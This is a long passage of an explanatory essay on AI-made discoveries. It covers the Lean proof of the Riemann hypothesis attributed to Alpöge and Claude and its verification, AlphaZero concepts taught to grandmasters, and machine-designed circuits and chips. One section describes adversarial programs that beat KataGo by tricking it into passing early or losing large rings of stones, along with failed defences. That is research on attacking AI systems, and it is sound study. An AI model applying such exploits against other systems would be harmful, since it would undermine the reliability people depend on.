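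The note gives some idea of the method, which Alpöge traces to Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov found an elementary proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. That version comes down to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of these points, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice over at 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for M of them, there can be at most D/M points.

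You can find out whether a polynomial has a repeated zero by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, which had kept the trick from working on ordinary primes. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the workaround, which is to imitate the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way to turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The chain has about √x links for a sum over primes up to x, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. No one would work through such a chain by hand, but a proof can treat chains of every length with one general argument.

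Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts, together with a great deal of other number theory, show that certain sums over primes stay below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x, across long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push one of these sums through the ceiling. So there are no zeros to the right of the line.
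3. The zeros are symmetrical, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. The other two are classical.

It's hard to say how much of the proof Alpöge found and how much Claude did. He chose the approach, and he had recognised one of the arguments in OpenAI's October release as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He also worked with Claude for weeks, whereas OpenAI mostly relied on single prompts. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits he has not mastered large parts of the result. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Each part of it belongs to a field with living experts, but few people, if any, know all of those fields well enough to use them. This may be the main way in which the proof was beyond humans.

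### How one checks 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any AI proof written in Lean. Volunteers from the Lean community asked all four about Alpöge's code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

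1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which specialists had already vetted. It takes any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, leaves out −2, −4, −6 and so on, also leaves out s = 1, and states that the real part of s is ½. The exception for 1 is a technicality. The zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.
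2. Does the code compile? Sutherland's computers had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Dozens of other people did the same, and their computers produced the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement, or a different one with the same name? Somebody could, by fraud or by accident, redefine the zeta function as a function that is never zero, and then the hypothesis would be trivially true. To rule this out, the volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and used nothing of Alpöge's. Two independent programs compared it with the theorem he had proved, and they matched.
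4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, accepted every file. Sutherland then ran checkers that other people had written from scratch. One of them, nanoda, got through the exported proof, a file of 62 gigabytes, in 28 minutes. The theorems also turned out to depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not slipped in any extra assumptions.

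On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence that the proof is correct. They noted that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved to be unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Sutherland also recorded problems with the checks. One checker ran out of time on five files and accepted them once he raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one of the structures in it, but a newer con-leche accepted it. Maier reported on 22 November that Lean's own kernel, which had already accepted every file one at a time, was still checking the complete export. That check no longer mattered after 26 November, when Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a much shorter proof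 of the same theorems through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

Claude helped to find the proof, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both used it to help run their checks. Relying on Claude's report of the outcome would be a serious weakness, but nobody has to, because the checkers are ordinary programs and Sutherland has published the files and instructions. A sceptic with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes.

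A Lean check covers only what is written in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper that Torres summarises, showed that the written text of OpenAI's September 2026 Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to its Lean code. The Lean code may establish the theorem, but a reader of the 166-page text would be studying an argument that no computer has checked. Alpöge published no written argument, so this mismatch could not arise.

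### How far people had understood it by early December

Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The figure was reported around the world, but a few days later he said it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. That is still about six times as long as the classification of finite simple groups, which had been the standard example of an enormous proof. Reading the 17 million lines of code at ten seconds each would take about 24 working years, so one person could do it in a career.

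Alpöge correctly expected that most of the length was unnecessary. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version in two editions. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, which would take five months to read at the same speed, and the compact one has about 76,000, which would take five or six weeks. Both prove the same theorems.

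Other people began to write the proof out in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide that AI models wrote under his direction. It covers only the original hypothesis and reduces the hard step to thirteen statements that it does not prove. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) lists two later accounts: a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also from Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that states which steps it still assumes without proof. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number systems, though its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean.

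Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear the number theorist talk about the proof. By then, experts could outline the proof and identify the hard part, but the written accounts still had gaps that only the Lean code filled. Buzzard had said in late November, "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and two weeks of work had only begun to change that.

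Two weeks is very little time, though, since mathematicians often spend months checking an important proof of a few hundred pages by a careful human author. Models that already existed also did much of the drafting and shortening here, and a pause on more capable ones would not have stopped that.

### The rival human proof

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote that the work was done entirely without AI and that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading it closely for months. Masullo had reportedly worked on the problem for more than a decade.

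A correct proof from Masullo would have mattered a great deal for the argument about a pause, because one person without AI would have reached the same theorem at almost the same moment. Nobody could then have used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what only AI can do.

But the draft does not prove it. About eight hours after the announcement, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself regards the manuscript as far from ready. According to McBurnett, about ninety people then translated the manuscript into Lean with the help of coding agents and found 293 statements that were false as printed. An author can often correct such slips, but the group also found that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis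 itself, so completing it would be as hard as solving the original problem.

Some number theorists had expected this. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), recalls rumours from around 2017 that Masullo had solved several of the biggest problems in the field. He thinks Vakil should not have lent the draft his authority, but that Masullo would still deserve praise if his ideas led to a new proof.

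So as of early December 2026 there was no human proof. Mathematicians had been trying for well over a century, and the most advanced human attempt anyone could produce had a gap as large as the problem itself. This is good evidence for the first premise of the objection to a pause, that humans would have been slow, though it does not show that they could never have found a proof.

### Is a proof that nobody understands worth having?

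De Toffoli and Duede, two philosophers of mathematics, think the celebrations were premature. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be intelligible and that people must be able to share it. Their reasoning is that a proof gives you grounds for belief that don't depend on anybody's word, because you can check it yourself, and you can only do that if you can follow it. On their definition, 17 million lines of Lean are not yet a proof in the full sense.

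This point about trust is weaker than it looks. Anyone can rerun the checkers, which requires trusting a few short programs that different people wrote independently. Mathematicians rely on each other at least as much. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians must trust colleagues for tools from outside their specialities, and that ordinary published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A mathematician who quotes a theorem from a 500-page paper has usually not checked every page.

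The point about understanding is stronger. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written after OpenAI's October release but before Alpöge's announcement, Klainerman (2026) argues that proving theorems is only how mathematicians validate what they find, and that their deeper aim is to understand how truths are connected. His best example starts with the formula everyone learns at school for solving equations with x² in them. There are longer formulas for x³ and x⁴, but in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists for x⁵. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have nearly forgotten Abel's proof, whereas Galois's idea transformed algebra.

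But the history of this example also supports the other side. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a nearly unreadable 500-page argument for the same result. It had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Abel later proved the result correctly in six pages, but his proof did not explain very much. The explanation that Klainerman admires came a few years after that, with Galois's theory. Mathematicians would have been wrong to refuse to count Abel's theorem as progress until somebody understood it properly.

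Terence Tao expects the same order of events to become normal. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, which McBurnett quotes, he argues that proofs used to be scarce and will soon be abundant, so mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs. He considers the last stage most valuable, when a theorem receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". He also calls AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

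The strongest evidence for Tao's view is how quickly the Riemann proof shrank, but a weakness is that it assumes enough people will do the work. Thousands of volunteers might work through the most famous theorem in mathematics, but the few hundred other results from October are less attractive, and there will be many more like them.

Meanwhile, people can use a theorem whose proof they do not understand. Maier points out that thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or one of its generalizations. Those that assumed only what Alpöge proved immediately became unconditional theorems, and their authors did not need to read any Lean. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number n is prime. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalized hypothesis is true, it is enough to run the test with every number up to 2(ln n)². For a number of 300 digits, that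 means about 950,000 runs. A number that passes them all is now certainly prime, whereas before November that depended on the hypothesis being true.

In practice this changes very little. Since 2002 programmers have had another method that gives certainty without the hypothesis, and most software uses a few dozen random trials, whose chance of error is negligible. Most of the theorem's other direct uses also change little, because mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for so long that anyone who needed it assumed it. The critics are right that the practical loss from proving it twenty years later would have been small, and that most of the proof's value is in its new ideas, which people can use only once they understand them.

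Mathematicians have also disagreed about whether Alpöge should have released the proof when he did. Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that one does not fully understand. Persiflage replies by asking whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. Until recently, he says, a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and mathematicians are not yet used to the change. He first compared Alpöge to someone taking a book off a shelf in an infinite library, but withdrew the comparison because it made the achievement sound too passive. Persiflage has the stronger argument, as long as the person who releases such a proof is open about not understanding it. Alpöge was open about this, and if he had waited until he understood the whole proof, the work of shortening and explaining it would have started later.

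### New methods or wide searches

Klainerman also doubts that AI can invent new concepts, as opposed to searching quickly among old ones. Gamburd reports that when Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, surveyed AI's successes in August 2026, he found mostly counterexamples. AI had found them by knowing a great deal and trying many paths that a human would have dismissed as unlikely to work. Gowers would be more impressed by theorems whose methods are new and surprising but which seem beautiful and natural in hindsight, and he proposes this as a test of whether AI can invent new concepts.

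The quasi-Riemann proof meets about half of this standard. It proves a general theorem, and it surprised the experts, but it combines old ideas in a new way, as many admired human proofs do. The Riemann proof may do better, because a chain of theta lifts as long as the square root of the sum seems to be new. Alpöge wrote that, once he had seen it, he could not imagine what else the length could have been. But he is hardly a neutral judge, and other people can't say whether the choice looks obvious in hindsight until they understand the method.

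Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, has suggested a harder test. He would give an AI no human mathematics, state a deep conjecture, and ask whether it is true. He expects the AI to fail. Neither proof shows whether he is right, because both depend heavily on theories that humans built. An AI without those theories might have got nowhere, but Alpöge would have needed them too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a much darker view of the Riemann proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that for thirty years people named it in advance more often than any other result as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He thinks the methods should work for anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. The comparison depends on how testable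 AI research is. A Lean checker can show clearly whether a proof is valid within minutes or hours. Researchers may have to run a new training method for weeks on expensive computers to learn whether it produces a better model, and the answer may still be unclear. The methods may well carry over to AI research, but probably less smoothly than they did from one theorem to another.

It is also unclear whether the Navier–Stokes proof passes Gowers's test, since nobody was known to have read the whole text when Gamburd wrote about it. He notes that its strategy came from a human programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing similar breakdowns by hand for a simpler, ideal fluid. People kept working on the problem after OpenAI announced its unreadable proof. On 20 November, the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a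 solution that, according to Williams, is stronger than OpenAI's.

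## What grandmasters learned from a superhuman chess program

Nobody can yet say how much mathematicians will learn from the Riemann proof, but researchers have run a small experiment on a similar question in chess. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind, Google's AI company, introduced AlphaZero in 2017. The program began with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself.

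1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and forecasts who will win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore promising lines several moves ahead. It usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
3. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess comes closer to the search's choice, and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.
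5. The improved network makes the search better too, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games in about nine hours. A person playing one-hour games without sleep would need 5,000 years to play that many. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that was already much stronger than any human, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that all the strong chess programs before it had relied on rules of thumb written for chess. The same design learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

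AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it must have been much better at judging which ones mattered. Grandmasters might be able to learn better judgement from AlphaZero, even though they could never search as fast as Stockfish.

Some of that judgement is familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, which was trained without human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, which they call alien. The drop may only mean that the deeper layers have already turned those concepts into a choice of move. A better way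 to find out whether a network contains knowledge that people lack is to try to teach them that knowledge.

### Turning the network's activity into puzzles

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues treated a concept as a pattern in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. Each artificial neuron outputs a number when the network processes a chess position. A concept gives each neuron a weight, and the weighted sum of the outputs measures how strongly the concept is present.

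To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, Schut and colleagues took positions where two versions of it disagreed about the best move. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the simplest set of weights that gave the preferred line the higher score at every step.

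Suppose a network had only three neurons, which output 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 4, 5 and 0 in a worse one. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 give the two lines scores of 1 and 0, so the third neuron is enough to distinguish them. One layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 neurons, and the weights had to work across a whole sequence of moves.

Many of the resulting concepts were already known or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. One filter tested whether a concept was teachable. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

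The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and on positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 17 of every thousand candidates passed both filters.

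The novelty filter is weaker than it sounds because it measures only what people have played. A grandmaster may fully understand an idea but rarely reach a position where it applies.

Each puzzle is a position in which AlphaZero's best line uses the concept. In one, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it further forward to attack a knight, which tempts Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and then puts it on the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

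Players normally count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, so most would reject the sacrifice at once. The plan is surprising at first and makes sense afterwards, which is some of what Gowers looks for in new mathematics.

### How the grandmasters did

All four players had held world titles. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in the first round. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's solutions, without being scored. In the last round they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the puzzles were assigned to rounds at random.

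| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but its own counts come to 9.)

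Every player improved, and the group nearly doubled its success rate. But the sample was small. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. If the teaching had no effect and each of those ten changes was equally likely to be up or down, eight or more would be improvements about one time in eighteen.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift the average) of only 0.12. That standard error is too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 cannot have one below about 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest.

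The study also had no control group. To rule out other explanations, some grandmasters should have solved the second set of puzzles without any teaching, or after studying unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The researchers made the second comparison for the student network but not for the humans. A player who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gain, though they argue that players this good already look for unobvious moves. That is reasonable, but the player whose score rose from zero to five had evidently been missing some of them.

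The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network failed to learn. This doesn't mean that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows is unteachable, since many of the discarded concepts were old ideas or applied to only one position. The result is therefore consistent with both Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers and the view that people could never understand some of AlphaZero's chess.

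It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They could apply the ideas to new positions, which is part of understanding, but explaining the ideas was harder. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what two puzzles on the same concept have in common. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can justify their moves in English. This might help, but a model could give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it chose the move.

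### Ten years of learning from Go programs

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for much longer. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. In March 2016 AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of the second game, at one in 10,000.

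Free programs of similar strength appeared in 2017, and professionals began to train with them. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used one to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. They found that professionals made better decisions and tried more new moves after superhuman AI arrived. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), by TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who thinks the same data show only a minimal effect, disagrees. A professional who memorised a program's usual openings without knowing why they are good would score better when a program graded the moves.

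*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring how tangled the positions are. In a tangled position, one move can affect several groups of stones across the board. Professional games were about equally tangled from 1980 to 2007. They became more tangled from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 after AlphaGo's win, and then settled at a higher level than before.

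This is good evidence that professionals' play changed and became more like the machines', but weaker evidence that they play better. Beginners' games are more complicated than masters' games because beginners leave many fights unfinished, and professionals still make more mistakes as the fights build up. AlphaGo can't have caused the rise from 2008, though earlier and weaker programs may have helped.

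The best human Go players have not caught up with the programs. In July 2026 the world number one, Shin Jinseo, lost the first game of a match against KataGo, a free program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a rare series win by a human. How much such a win means depends on the terms, since strong players often take a head start of a stone or two against programs.

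### A bad player that beats superhuman programs

A program can also beat KataGo without playing Go well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to a move, and it learned only from its own moves, so it became good at beating KataGo and at little else.

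The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

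Human amateurs easily beat the attacker, yet it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo considered ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. This may be a clearer case of a person learning from a machine than the chess experiment, because professionals had used KataGo for years and nobody is known to have exploited the weakness until a program found it.

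Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. The updated program stopped the original attack, but a new version of the attack won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo considered 65,536 positions per move.
2. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against attackers that also kept improving. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of games at a moderate search setting. It won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions.
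3. They built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games.

The defences did make attacks require more resources, and Tseng and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually work. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which never exploits it.

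### From games to science

The Go results show that a superhuman average record isn't enough reason to trust an AI's answer in a particular case. KataGo's confidence was also unreliable, since it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in games it was about to lose. A new drug designed by an AI still needs its own trial, no matter how good the AI's earlier drugs were.

The blind spots also matter more when someone is looking for them. No one chooses proteins to exploit weaknesses in the model that predicts their shapes, so a model with gaps like KataGo's could still be right about nearly all proteins. But someone attacking a hospital's network does look for weaknesses, so these results are a stronger argument against relying on AI for security than against using it to find medicines. Bacteria are a partial exception because they can evolve resistance to a medicine.

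Science is also harder for an AI to learn than chess. The rules of chess are fixed and fully known, each game ends in a clear result, and playing another game takes almost no time. A biologist whose experiments take a week each could run about 2,000 in a forty-year career, while AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours. Mathematics is in between, since Lean can quickly check a proof but no program can determine whether a new definition is worth having.

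Teaching what an AI knows is also likely to be harder in science than in chess. Schut and colleagues could mark the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's, and everyone agreed on what the pieces were and how they moved. In biology there may be no answer key, and biologists may have no word for the AI's concept. A student who learned a false idea from an AI might find out only after a year of failed experiments.

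But the basic approach could carry over. Researchers can look for cases where an AI's choices differ from those of experts, group the cases that seem to share a reason, and test whether people who study some cases in a group do better on the others. This doesn't require a more capable AI. AlphaZero dates from 2017 and plays only board games, so a pause on more powerful general-purpose models would not affect this research. The limit on the chess study was the grandmasters' time, which allowed each of them only 36 to 48 puzzles.

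## Machine-designed circuits, chips and detectors

An engineer's design has to work as a physical object, unlike AlphaZero's ideas, which only have to win games. Since the 1990s, search programs have produced several designs that the researchers who used them could not at first explain, including a circuit that tells two tones apart, chips for wireless communication, and detectors for gravitational waves. People have built the circuit and some of the chips, but the detectors still exist only in simulation.

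### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes how Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a program design a circuit by trial and error in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change. The chip is a grid of small cells, each of which combines signals from its neighbours according to a simple logical rule. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set the cells' rules and connections, which allows about 10⁵⁴² settings.

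The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by timing the waves, but Thompson allowed no clock and no outside components. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time such slow waves by itself. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search resembled breeding:

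1. The program wrote 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones.
3. It copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. To make the other 49, it favoured parents with high scores, often joined part of one string to part of another, and changed two or three bits at random.
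4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations.

No circuit in the first generation could do the task, and the best one produced a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared about 600 generations later. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

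Thompson then froze cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. A few of those had no connection that could affect the output, yet freezing one of them made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

This circuit was unexplained, but there is no reason to think it was incomprehensible. Physicists know the laws that govern silicon and metal, but to explain the circuit fully, Thompson would have needed equations for every piece of both, all interacting at once. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes another of Thompson's circuits, which could tell a spoken "go" from "stop", and reports that Thompson did not know how that one worked either.

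The dependence on stray physical effects made the circuit unreliable. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range used during the search, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed it to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he moved it to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

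Thompson's paper doesn't report testing the circuit on other chips of the same type, though popular retellings often say it failed on them. The paper does raise the concern that it might fail, and proposes scoring every circuit on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that depends on the quirks of one chip scores badly.

Ordinary digital designers avoid the problem by giving up most of what a cell can do. They treat every signal as on or off, and usually keep the whole circuit in step with a clock. These rules use more silicon, but they let people understand a design and let it work on every chip the factory makes. Thompson thinks his circuit took up much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, though he admits a genius might prove him wrong.

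### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

People still design most radio chips by hand. At tens of gigahertz, a signal's wavelength on a chip is only a few millimetres, so the shape of each piece of metal affects the signal. Designers normally choose a familiar arrangement of standard parts and then adjust it, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, a paper from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton. In a talk abstract for the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society, Sengupta argues for a different approach on the grounds that there is no reason to believe the familiar arrangements are the best.

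His group starts with the performance it wants and works backwards to a layout. A patent document, *Deep Learning-Enabled Inverse Design of mm-Wave Impedance Matching Circuits and Power Amplifiers*, describes one such method. The program divides an area of the chip into square pixels, each either metal or empty. A grid of 16 by 16 pixels allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts, or about 10⁷⁷. A neural network predicts how much of a signal each layout would pass on and how much it would reflect, at every frequency of interest. This is much faster than solving the equations of electromagnetism for each layout. An evolutionary search, similar in principle to Thompson's, then varies the layouts and keeps the ones with the best predictions.

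The group published its best-known results in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the method does in hours what would have taken people weeks. The headline quotes Sengupta, who also said that the chips can work better, according to The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Many of the generated designs reportedly did not work. The newsletter article *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* says that the group manufactured a handful, and that these worked.

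A high failure rate matters less here than it would for a medicine, because an engineer can test a doubtful layout in a full electromagnetic simulation before paying anyone to make it. But it does mean that the measured chips are the best of a larger set of designs.

Liu, Karahan and Sengupta had earlier used the method to build an amplifier that works from 30 to 94 gigahertz, with a maximum output of about 47 to 89 milliwatts depending on the frequency. Its measured bandwidth was wider than that of any other silicon amplifier in its frequency class with a peak efficiency above 20%. A narrower amplifier could still be the better choice for a phone that uses only one band. In 2026 Sengupta claimed more broadly in *IEEE Spectrum* that the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human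 ones* summarises his article.

Other groups now use similar methods. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) applied pixels, a neural network and an evolutionary search to a type of amplifier that saves power when the signal is weak. The Princeton layouts used a single layer of metal, although a modern chip can have two dozen. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes algorithms from Chenna, a University of Southern California researcher, that use several layers, which makes the chips smaller and better. Size matters because a square millimetre of chip can cost from $5,000 to $200,000. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that such algorithms can lay out the whole core of an amplifier, including transistors,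 in a few days.

Sengupta's remark that humans cannot really understand the designs is true in one sense. An engineer can simulate the current in every pixel, so nothing about the chip's operation is hidden. But the engineer may not be able to identify one group of pixels that filters the signal and another that splits it. There may be no explanation of such a layout much shorter than the simulation.

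This does not seem to have discouraged the industry. In August 2025 Princeton announced a grant of nearly $10 million for Sengupta to develop the method, with the defence company RTX and the design-software companies Keysight and Cadence as partners (Princeton University, *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, 2025).

### Detectors for gravitational waves

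Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. The two LIGO detectors in the United States look for them by splitting a laser beam, sending each half down a four-kilometre arm, and recombining the halves. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes the recombined light.

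The physicists Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025. They first estimated how many arrangements are possible with one laser, n beam splitters and m mirrors.

1. Each beam splitter can face two ways, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities.
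2. The first splitter has to go in the laser beam. Each splitter turns one path into several, so the second has three possible places, the third has five, and so on. That gives 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 1).
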